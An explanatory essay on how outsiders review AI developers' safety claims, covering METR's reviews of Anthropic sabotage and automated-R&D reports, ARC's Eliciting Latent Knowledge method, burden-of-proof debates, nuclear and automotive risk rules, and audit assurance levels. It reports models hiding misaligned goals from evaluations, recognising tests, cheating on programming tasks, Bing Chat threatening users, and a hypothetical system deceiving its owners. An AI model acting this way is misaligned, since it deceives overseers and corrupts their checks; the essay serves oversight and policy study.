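Access made the biggest difference in the earliest of these reviews, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that Anthropic hadn't trained the model's written reasoning to look acceptable, since such training might teach a model to leave out its real reasons. Anthropic answered that any training pressure of this kind had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised its report to correct the error, which no outsider could have found in the published text.

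METR also wanted to know whether staff agreed with the company's answers, so it asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published. It found no substantial inconsistency, though interviewing one volunteer is a very limited check.

Anthropic asked METR to comment on the redactions in the public versions of its sabotage reports. In 2025 METR judged the redactions justified and persuaded the company to describe some of the missing material in general terms. In 2026 Anthropic redacted five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) calls these redactions reasonable overall, although METR thought part of one passage could have been public. Readers can't check a redaction themselves, but a reviewer who has seen the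 hidden text can tell them whether it would change the argument.

### The dispute over evaluation awareness

In 2025 Anthropic argued that a model hiding bad motives would probably reveal them somewhere in its written reasoning. METR's main disagreement was that Opus 4 could be reasoning about misaligned goals "instinctively", without writing anything down and without this being obvious in Anthropic's tests. METR thought this was unlikely. It raised evaluation awareness as a separate significant issue, because recognising a test might also be simple enough to do without written reasoning. METR made evaluation awareness part of its main disagreement in the Opus 4.6 review.

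In assessing Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied partly on test scenarios generated afresh for each run, so the model couldn't have seen them before. METR expected the model to recognise them as artificial anyway. A new scenario can still be far-fetched. METR also listed undesirable behaviour that made it doubt the assessment. For example, on one set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably over twice as often as its predecessor, although METR didn't compare the two rigorously. If Anthropic missed this kind of behaviour, it might also have missed something worse.

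METR therefore marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment. It still agreed that the overall risk was very low, partly because it accepted a separate claim that the model's limited abilities would make ambitious harmful action very difficult. But METR also had significant objections to the evidence for that claim, for which Anthropic relied heavily on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff.

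### Agreement based on a quiet deployment

METR (2026) explains part of this gap between weak evidence and a confident conclusion. METR acknowledges that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been public for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations". This admission is useful because it shows that some of METR's confidence came from outside Anthropic's argument.

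A lack of reported incidents is better evidence against some dangers than others. Many people want to automate research, and anyone who succeeded would have good reason to announce it, so months without such reports are fair evidence that the model can't do it. A lack of reports is weaker evidence against covert sabotage, because there would be none whether the model sabotaged work undetected or never tried. Even for incidents that everyone would notice, four weeks without one only puts an upper bound of about 11% on the daily probability, by the 3/n rule, which is far too high to rule out a rare catastrophe.

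The record was also incomplete, because Anthropic hadn't yet discovered the January break-in when METR finished its Opus 4.6 review. The break-in doesn't refute METR's conclusion, since it happened in a test rather than in public use.

Evidence from deployment also arrives too late to support the decision to deploy. Anthropic sent METR its Opus 4.6 sabotage report in February, and METR finished its review in March, when the model was already in public use. The review could influence later reports and safeguards, but not the release of Opus 4.6.

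### A weak argument for a true conclusion

In its most critical review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR judges the risk separately from the argument, agreeing that the risk is very low but finding Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic's main evidence was again the staff survey, which asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

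The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the results would have been the same whether all 16 people put the chance at 40% or at 1%. Five people at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five, and four of them then gave the lowest answer. The fifth never answered the question directly, yet Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. METR (2026) treated this as a significant flaw in the original report, but removed the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

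METR also doubts that staff can judge such things accurately. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. This weakens the survey as evidence in either direction, though it doesn't suggest that Anthropic's staff underestimated Opus 4.6, since the programmers in the trial overestimated AI.

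METR rates its objections as minor, significant or critical, and it has never used "critical" in these reviews. It probably would have used it for automated R&D if it could not have relied on its own test results and the absence of public reports of a model automating research. The ratings alone don't show how close Anthropic's argument came to failing.

Outsiders can instead build their own assessment. They choose the pathways, gather the evidence and write the conclusion, as METR did in its *Frontier Risk Report*. Reviewing a developer's argument takes fewer resources and can find errors that only insiders' documents reveal, but the developer decides which questions the argument covers. An independent assessment can cover dangers that the developer left out, though it requires at least as much access.

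METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated R&D, but not the two sections on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's rating of biological risk had overlooked the contractors' platforms where its filters were off, and a reviewer who read only the argument could easily have missed them too. A reviewer would have been more likely to find the gap by asking Anthropic to list every route to its models and prove that the filters ran on each one.

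Outsiders have since examined some of Anthropic's claims about biological risk. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, published on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the model probably doesn't reach Anthropic's higher threshold for chemical and biological risk. But the reviewers think this level of evaluation will probably be too shallow for more powerful models. They want independent risk assessments and more tests with human participants.

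### Proposals that nobody can test yet

Some safety mechanisms are for AI systems that don't exist yet, so reviewers have no test results to examine. For such proposals, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety, uses a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder suggests a way to train a safe system, and the breaker describes a situation in which the proposal would fail. The builder then changes the proposal or abandons it.

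Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu presented the method in ARC's report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while its owners watch through a camera. A thief might tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after the real one is gone. The system may have detected that the diamond is missing, and the owners want it to report this.

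The builder proposes to train the system to answer questions about the diamond. The owners reward correct answers in thousands of cases where they know the truth, hoping that the system will also answer honestly in cases they can't judge. The breaker describes a system that has instead learned to predict what a person watching the camera would believe. That person is right in all the training cases, so this system earns the same reward as an honest one. But when the camera image falsely shows the diamond in place, it answers that the diamond is safe.

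The builder might reply that the owners could use other AI tools to investigate harder cases and add them to the training. This makes some deceptions easier to catch. The breaker can answer that the system may learn to predict what people with those tools would believe, and that some deceptions might fool these people too. The builder now needs a way to reward honesty, not just agreement with the best available human judgement.

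The exchange costs almost nothing and identifies a flaw before anyone spends money on training. But the breaker has shown only that the dishonest system is possible, not that training would produce it. ARC sets this strict standard because it wants methods that work even in bad cases. A proposal that fails the standard could still work in practice, and one that passes might have a flaw that nobody has thought of. Similarly, a safeguard might survive a red team that never tried the right attack.

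In early 2022 ARC invited the public to propose solutions to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows. It received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32 of them, but nobody solved the problem. This is good evidence that the problem is hard, but a risk model needs the probability that a particular system will deceive its owners, and a contest can't supply that. Researchers could start to estimate it by building cases where they secretly know the truth but the usual human judge would be wrong, and then counting how often trained systems answer honestly.

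### Whether opposition improves judgement

Barrett and colleagues followed Nancy Leveson's advice and set out to show that DeepMind's system wasn't safe to deploy. Psychologists and management researchers have studied this kind of assigned opposition for decades, mostly in groups that discuss a problem briefly.

David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986) asked groups of business students to analyse a company's strategy. Groups that included a *devil's advocate*, a member assigned to criticise the plan, produced better recommendations than groups that sought agreement, as did groups that debated two opposing plans. But members of the agreement-seeking groups were happier with the process and accepted the result more readily. Organisations could therefore drop adversarial review because people dislike it, even if it improves their decisions.

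Genuine disagreement seems to help more than assigned disagreement. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups in which one person really held a minority view with groups in which someone only argued for one. The groups with a real dissenter produced more and better solutions. In a related experiment, people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of further reasons for the opinion they already held. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002) found that groups choosing information before a business decision searched less one-sidedly when their members really disagreed, and that a devil's advocate had a weaker effect.

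These results suggest choosing at least some reviewers who already doubt the developer's conclusion. They also support asking reviewers for separate written judgements before any discussion, as the DeepMind team did, because a group can't consider a disagreement that nobody has mentioned. However, a committed sceptic may dismiss good evidence as readily as an author dismisses unfavourable evidence.

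The experiments are only a rough guide to external review. A reviewer who works for months can check facts, and a miscounted survey answer is still a mistake even if the person who finds it was playing a role. A reviewer's sincerity probably matters more for judgements that can't be settled by checking documents, such as whether a model recognises artificial tests.

Reviews change what developers write. An earlier draft of METR's 2025 review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed three significant and nine minor ones, largely because Anthropic had answered questions and revised its report. In 2026, Anthropic again revised its sabotage report after seeing a draft review. METR had initially found significant problems in the reasoning for Anthropic's claim that its training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals. After the revision, which improved the argument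 for the same model, METR rated that reasoning as sufficient.

A review reduces risk only if it leads someone to change a safeguard or a decision. METR recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming product, from 10% of activity to nearly all of it. Whether Anthropic adopted that advice would be better evidence of the review's effect than the number of resolved objections. To measure whether reviews improve judgement, a developer could have its staff predict what a model will do in later tests, before and after reading the review, and compare the errors.

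### Independence, payment and access

An outside reviewer can still fail to challenge the developer. QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, approved the manufacturer's work without reading the reports properly, according to Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry. A public review should therefore record which documents the reviewers read, which questions they asked and which answers they could verify.

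Payment can influence reviewers even when they read everything. In the Gujarat experiment, pollution auditors reported more truthfully once the plants they inspected no longer chose or paid them. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though companies have given it free access and computing credits. Refusing payment removes the most direct conflict of interest. But a reviewer that needs a company's cooperation for its next project could still hesitate to criticise it, and readers cannot tell from METR's published reviews whether that happens.

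METR's access also came with conditions. In 2025 it had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check its review only for confidential information, and Anthropic made no changes. In 2026 METR disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication altogether, an arrangement METR wants to end. As part of this process, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about the model's training. Anthropic had the same veto over the automated R&D review but let METR publish it despite its criticisms.

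A veto can mislead the public even if the company rarely uses it. If three of ten reviews were unfavourable and the company blocked them, outsiders would see only the seven favourable ones. Anthropic reduced this danger by letting METR disclose throughout that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if the review had never been published. Barrett and colleagues worked mainly from public documents, which left them free to publish whatever they concluded but unable to find errors that appeared only in DeepMind's files.

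Anthropic also has internal reviewers. Its Alignment Stress-Testing Team wrote separate reviews of the sabotage reports and shared drafts with METR. For its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave that team and its wider technical staff access to the redacted passages, and it asks all reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate. Employees can see more than outsiders and raise problems earlier, but they depend on the company for their jobs. Their reviews are therefore most convincing when outsiders can read them in full and compare them with external reviews.

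Anthropic's current policy sets rules for external reviewers' selection, timing and access, but these don't guarantee that every risk report gets an outside review. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors, could have requested an external review of the August report and had not done so. That report covered events only up to 15 July, so it left out the test break-ins that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July. A regulator with legal powers, such as the EU's AI Office, could give reviewers access without giving the developer a veto.

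## Standards for accepting a safety claim

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. A regulator reading METR's review would still have to decide whether the model could stay on the market. That decision depends on the *burden of proof*, which determines who must supply the evidence and who loses if it is missing, and the *standard of proof*, which is how strong the evidence must be. Anthropic's own evidence didn't meet the burden if the company had to show that the risk was acceptable, but critics didn't meet it either if they had to show danger.

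### Three positions

Engineers who work on safety-critical systems expect the developer to show that a system is safe. Feakins and colleagues cite a definition that requires the developer's safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". On this view, a developer whose tests find no problem still has to explain which of its decisions made the system safe. One proposal for AI would turn successful safety arguments into fixed rules. Feakins and colleagues oppose this because what makes one system safe may not suit another.

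Others put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict AI. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) responded to the debate over SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed. The 17 researchers write that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They warn that major legislation could do more harm than good if lawmakers don't clearly understand the risks. They want research on how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines, and on how to reduce it. A stricter version of this position would also require proof that a measure works before anyone imposes it. Few AI safety measures could meet that standard, since researchers have rarely tested one in a randomised trial.

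Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that some evidence will arrive only after a disaster, and some only if the law forces companies to disclose it. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% per flight, but they helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

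Casper and colleagues separate *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing information. They list 15 goals, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15, while the United States, Britain and Canada had each adopted only one, a government AI institute.

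| Position | Who must supply evidence | What happens while it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The developer must show that risk is acceptable | The developer | The system stays off the market |
| A measure must show a benefit | Whoever proposes the measure | The developer carries on as before |
| Action should not wait for disaster or voluntary disclosure | The developer, under a legal duty | Disclosure rules apply; stricter limits may wait |

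### The cost of each error

Despite the contrast in their papers' titles, Bommasani's and Casper's groups agreed by 2025 on much of the process regulation that Casper and colleagues wanted. Bommasani and colleagues had also called for more transparency, better monitoring after release and perhaps a register of capable models. In 2025, Bommasani and a larger group went further, recommending that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices and give good-faith outside researchers legal protection.

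The remaining disagreement is mostly about which mistake would be worse. Suppose a rule costs C whether or not the danger is real, and prevents harm worth H if it is. The rule is worth imposing if the probability of the danger is greater than C/H. A duty to register models that costs $2 million and would prevent $100 million of harm passes this test at any probability above 2%. A ban that costs $600 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm needs a probability above 60%. Someone who thinks the danger is 20% likely should support the registration duty and oppose the ban. Someone with the same estimate who expects the ban to prevent $10 billion of harm should support both. These two people agree about the evidence for the danger, so more tests of whether it exists might not resolve their disagreement over the ban.

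The dispute over computing thresholds follows this pattern. Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Bommasani and colleagues objected that no solid evidence supported the chosen numbers. Casper and colleagues agree that computing power can be a poor guide to risk, which would matter a great deal for a ban. But they reply that a badly chosen number for a registration requirement mainly causes some companies to do unnecessary paperwork.

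Casper and colleagues are probably right that a registration duty costs little, but their list also includes independent risk assessments, which can take months of skilled work. Process rules can also give false assurance if nobody acts on the reports filed. Casper and colleagues respond more convincingly to the worry that such rules lead to heavier regulation. They argue that lawmakers would have to choose the heavier rules, and would do so because the new information had persuaded them.

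### Who holds the data

A developer knows far more about its models than a regulator does, so the burden of proof also affects whether anyone collects the evidence. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that a new test would reveal a danger, and that dealing with it would delay a product at a cost of $500 million. If the regulator has to prove danger, running the test costs the company an expected $50 million with no commercial gain. But if the company has to prove safety, it can't sell the product without running the test.

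Casper and colleagues give evidence that companies respond to incentives not to document or disclose safety problems. Legal guides advise businesses against writing down dangers, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. A report would have helped other researchers, but publishing one wasn't in Microsoft's interest.

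Casper and colleagues also compare some calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's campaign to delay regulation. S.J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Companies can misuse a demand for evidence, as this history shows, but that doesn't show that any particular demand is a misuse. Casper and colleagues also object that the 2024 statement didn't list the industry affiliations of five of its 17 authors. A later note acknowledged unlisted affiliations without naming them. Readers deserved to know about these interests, but the argument that a bad law can do net harm doesn't depend on who makes it.

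Both sides could accept rules agreed on before the evidence arrives. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a blueprint that matches possible findings, such as a specific dangerous capability, to policy responses. An article in Transformer, a publication about AI policy, describes a similar "tripwire" rule. If a model showed a specified dangerous capability, its developer could deploy it only if a determined person would reliably fail to get the model to use that capability for them. Such a rule restricts nobody until the capability appears and leaves less room to argue about the response afterwards.

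A tripwire works only if someone looks for the capability and reports it honestly, and Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to. A tripwire therefore needs the disclosure and outside testing that Casper and colleagues want. It also shouldn't require every expert to agree. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* acknowledges that consensus will be difficult because the AI community is divided on core issues.

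### How much added risk a reactor may have

Older industries have had to decide how large a change in risk must be before it needs special justification. *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), or Regulatory Guide 1.174, is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for companies seeking its approval to change a reactor's design or operation. One of its main measures is *core damage frequency*, the expected number of accidents a year that damage a reactor's core.

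| Calculated increase per reactor per year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) | Considers it without requiring a figure for total risk |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Considers it only if the total is reasonably shown to be below 10⁻⁴ |
| Above 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000) | Would not normally consider it |

If each of 100 reactors increased its annual probability of core damage by 10⁻⁶, the fleet would average one extra core damage accident every 10,000 years. At 10⁻⁵ each, it would average one every 1,000 years. The limits for a large early release of radioactive material are ten times lower.

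The guide covers both the increase in risk and the total, which partly prevents many small increases from adding up to a large risk. A reactor that starts at 2 × 10⁻⁵ would reach 10⁻⁴ after eight increases of 10⁻⁵. Increases below 10⁻⁶ could still accumulate without anyone calculating the total, so the guide also covers tracking cumulative changes.

The NRC describes the numerical boundaries as approximate and reviews a request more closely as the result approaches one. The company must also preserve several layers of defence, keep adequate safety margins and monitor what happens after the change. It must justify its methods and data, and check whether reasonable alternative assumptions would change the conclusion. The NRC says it could have allowed larger increases in risk, but chose a stricter policy because of uncertainty and because new safety problems continue to emerge even in a mature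 industry.

### Reasonable practicability and scaled rigour

Under British law, employers and operators must reduce many risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), even if those risks are already fairly low. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, takes its definition from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The owner must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a measure only if it shows that these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

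This test is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. An ordinary comparison would reject a safeguard that costs £1.5 million and prevents £1 million of expected harm. Under ALARP, the company might still have to adopt it, because a cost 1.5 times the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate. In *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE tells inspectors to deduct any savings to the company, such as lower replacement costs, from the cost of the measure. But HSE acknowledges that the courts have given little guidance on what ALARP means, so companies and regulators can disagree about borderline cases.

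Another approach, used by carmakers, is to require more rigorous work for greater dangers. The international standard ISO 26262 rates a possible malfunction from 1 to 3 for severity, 1 to 4 for exposure (how often a car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous), and 1 to 3 for controllability (how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm), with higher numbers being worse. In effect, engineers add the three ratings. A total of 10 requires the most demanding level of development and testing, 9, 8 and 7 require progressively less, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality control.

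An AI developer could use similar ratings to decide how much evidence to collect before release. Help with a biological weapon would get the highest severity rating. It would also be rated hard to control, because nobody can take back an answer once a user has read it. Limiting access to vetted customers would reduce exposure. If an agent has permission to change computer systems, requiring a delay before each major change would make its errors easier to control. The ratings help a developer decide where to be most careful, but they don't show that the resulting risk is acceptable.

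### Why AI lacks the data these rules assume

No reactor has run long enough to demonstrate an accident rate of 10⁻⁵ a year directly. By the 3/n rule, that would take 300,000 years without an accident. Nuclear engineers instead combine the failure rates of individual parts, which they can estimate from long records of similar equipment. Suppose a power loss occurs once in ten years, the main backup fails once in 1,000 attempts and a second backup fails once in 100. If the failures are independent, all three occur together at a rate of 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁶ a year.

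AI developers rarely have comparable records. They replace models every few months, and a filter's failure rate depends on what attackers try next. Two filters may also fail together, so multiplying their failure rates can make the pair look far safer than it is. The top of Luca Righetti's range for epidemic risk with a future AI system was almost 90 times the bottom, and a regulator couldn't use an estimate that wide to enforce limits only ten times apart.

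NRC guidance recognises three sources of uncertainty: the values in a model, the model's structure, and whatever the model leaves out. Averages can deal reasonably well with uncertainty about the values. The effect of what the model leaves out is the hardest to estimate, and the guidance gives the example of how an organisation's performance affects the risk from its reactor. Leaving this out would be serious for AI, because staff mistakes contributed to Anthropic's missing filters and to the break-ins during tests.

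AI regulators can still borrow much from these rules without copying their numbers. They can require developers to justify their methods, limit both added and total risk, preserve several layers of protection and keep monitoring after release. They should also decide what counts as acceptable before anyone sees the results. Ziosi and colleagues place that decision in the planning stage of risk management, before risks are identified and analysed.

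### One filter, two decisions

Evidence that is strong enough for one decision can be far too weak for another. Suppose a developer has tested a filter that costs $2 million a year, including the value of the legitimate work it blocks. From the results, the developer estimates a 30% chance that the filter removes 90% of the harm a deployment would add, a 50% chance that it removes half, and a 20% chance that it removes none because attackers will share a way around it. The expected reduction is 0.3 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 52%.

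The developer could use the filter on a model it already sells, or rely on the filter to release a much more dangerous model. The developer has decided that the new model may add no more than $100 million of expected harm a year.

| | Model already on sale | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Added harm a year without the filter | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Expected reduction from the filter | $10.4 million | $520 million |
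| Expected added harm with the filter | $9.6 million | $480 million |
| Reduction needed to justify the decision | 10% | 90% |
| Decision | Adopt the filter | Don't release the model |

For the model already on sale, the filter is worth its cost if it removes more than 10% of the added harm, and the developer expects it to remove about 50%. If it removes none, the developer loses $2 million. For the new model, the filter must remove at least 90% of the added harm to keep the release within the limit. If it removes none, the release exceeds the limit by $900 million a year.

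More testing might not make the new model acceptable. Even if further tests ruled out the possibility that the filter does nothing, the expected reduction would rise only to 65%, leaving $350 million of added harm. Restricting the model to vetted customers could help more. If that alone cut the added harm by 90%, the expected harm with the filter would be $48 million, and if the filter turned out to do nothing, the harm would be $100 million, which is the limit.

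It makes sense to assign the burden of proof separately for each decision. Someone who opposes adding a cheap filter to a product already in use should have to show that the filter does harm or wastes money, but a developer that cites the same filter as a reason to release a dangerous model should have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Levels of assurance for audits

Even a high standard of proof does little if an auditor has to take the developer's word for the facts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit can support. Auditors get more access and time at each higher level.

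| Level, duration and rough cost | Access the auditor needs | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of a model, with filters on and off; some internal documents; key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic safeguard failures | Differences between documents and actual practice |
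| AAL-2: months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings; safety cases, test logs and incident records; staff from several departments | Careless practice; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs |
| AAL-3: several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant staff; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
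| AAL-4: continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

The costs are loose estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 with enough investment. They were much less sure about the higher levels, suggesting early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4 if major investment began soon. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from wider auditing, but the table is useful even to readers who doubt the recommendations.

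An assurance level describes how likely the auditor's conclusion is to be right, not whether the system is safe. An AAL-3 audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible, so a regulator also needs to read the conclusion.

An AAL-1 audit of Anthropic's public product would probably have found working biological filters but missed the contractor platforms where the filters were off. An AAL-2 audit could also have missed those platforms unless the auditor happened to sample them. An AAL-3 audit would have included them because it covers every system. METR's 2025 sabotage review seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2, because METR interviewed only one employee, while AAL-2 involves interviewing staff in several departments and repeating some of the company's own tests.

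Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to lapse when an assumption no longer holds. A new tool, a looser filter or a different group of users could each invalidate an earlier result. Some parts of a company change faster than others, so auditors might review management once a year but monitor filter settings continuously. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the company should pay the auditor, which the White House accord doesn't require.

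The right standard for accepting a safety claim depends on how much harm a mistake would cause. A $1 million audit would be hard to justify for a $2 million filter on the model already on sale. For the new model, which might add $1 billion of harm a year, the same audit would cost 0.1% of one year's possible harm.

### When a test and an incident disagree

If a safeguard does well in tests and then fails in use, the first step is to check whether the test and the incident involved the same version in the same setting. For example, Anthropic's missing filters were no reason to doubt its strong red-team results, because those tests were run with the filters switched on.

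If the test and the incident concern the same safeguard, averaging them would be a mistake. A single bypass disproves a claim that nobody can get past the filter. If the claim is about how often people get past it, the developer can estimate how likely the incident would have been with a strong filter and with a weak one.

Suppose 5% of skilled testers could beat a strong filter within four weeks and 30% could beat a weak one. After testing its filter, a developer is 90% confident that it is strong, or odds of 9 to 1. An outsider then beats the filter in two days. The developer estimates that the chance of such an incident by now was 2% if the filter is strong and 40% if it is weak. Multiplying the original odds by 0.02/0.40 gives 0.45 to 1, so the developer's confidence that the filter is strong falls to about 31%.

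More testing could restore that confidence. Each independent tester who fails for four weeks multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, so about ten such failures would bring confidence back to 90%. The failures would count for much less if the testers didn't know how the outsider had succeeded, because they might never try the method that worked.

More caution is needed in the opposite conflict, where a test finds a serious weakness but no incident follows, because a lack of incidents is often weak evidence of safety. The NRC guide shows how to treat a bad record alongside a good calculation. A company usually doesn't have to work out its reactor's total risk if the calculated increase in risk is very small. But if the reactor's history suggests a safety problem, the company may have to explain why it shouldn't be reducing the risk instead.

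Developers often have to act before they can resolve a conflict. Suppose pausing a test for a day costs $200,000, while continuing would cause $50 million of harm if an alert is real. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance that the alert is real exceeds 0.4%, so staff would need to be more than 99.6% sure it is false before continuing. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts is therefore right to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Brundage and colleagues apply similar reasoning to audits. A serious incident would trigger a new review, so a company couldn't keep relying on an earlier favourable finding while people argued about what the incident meant.
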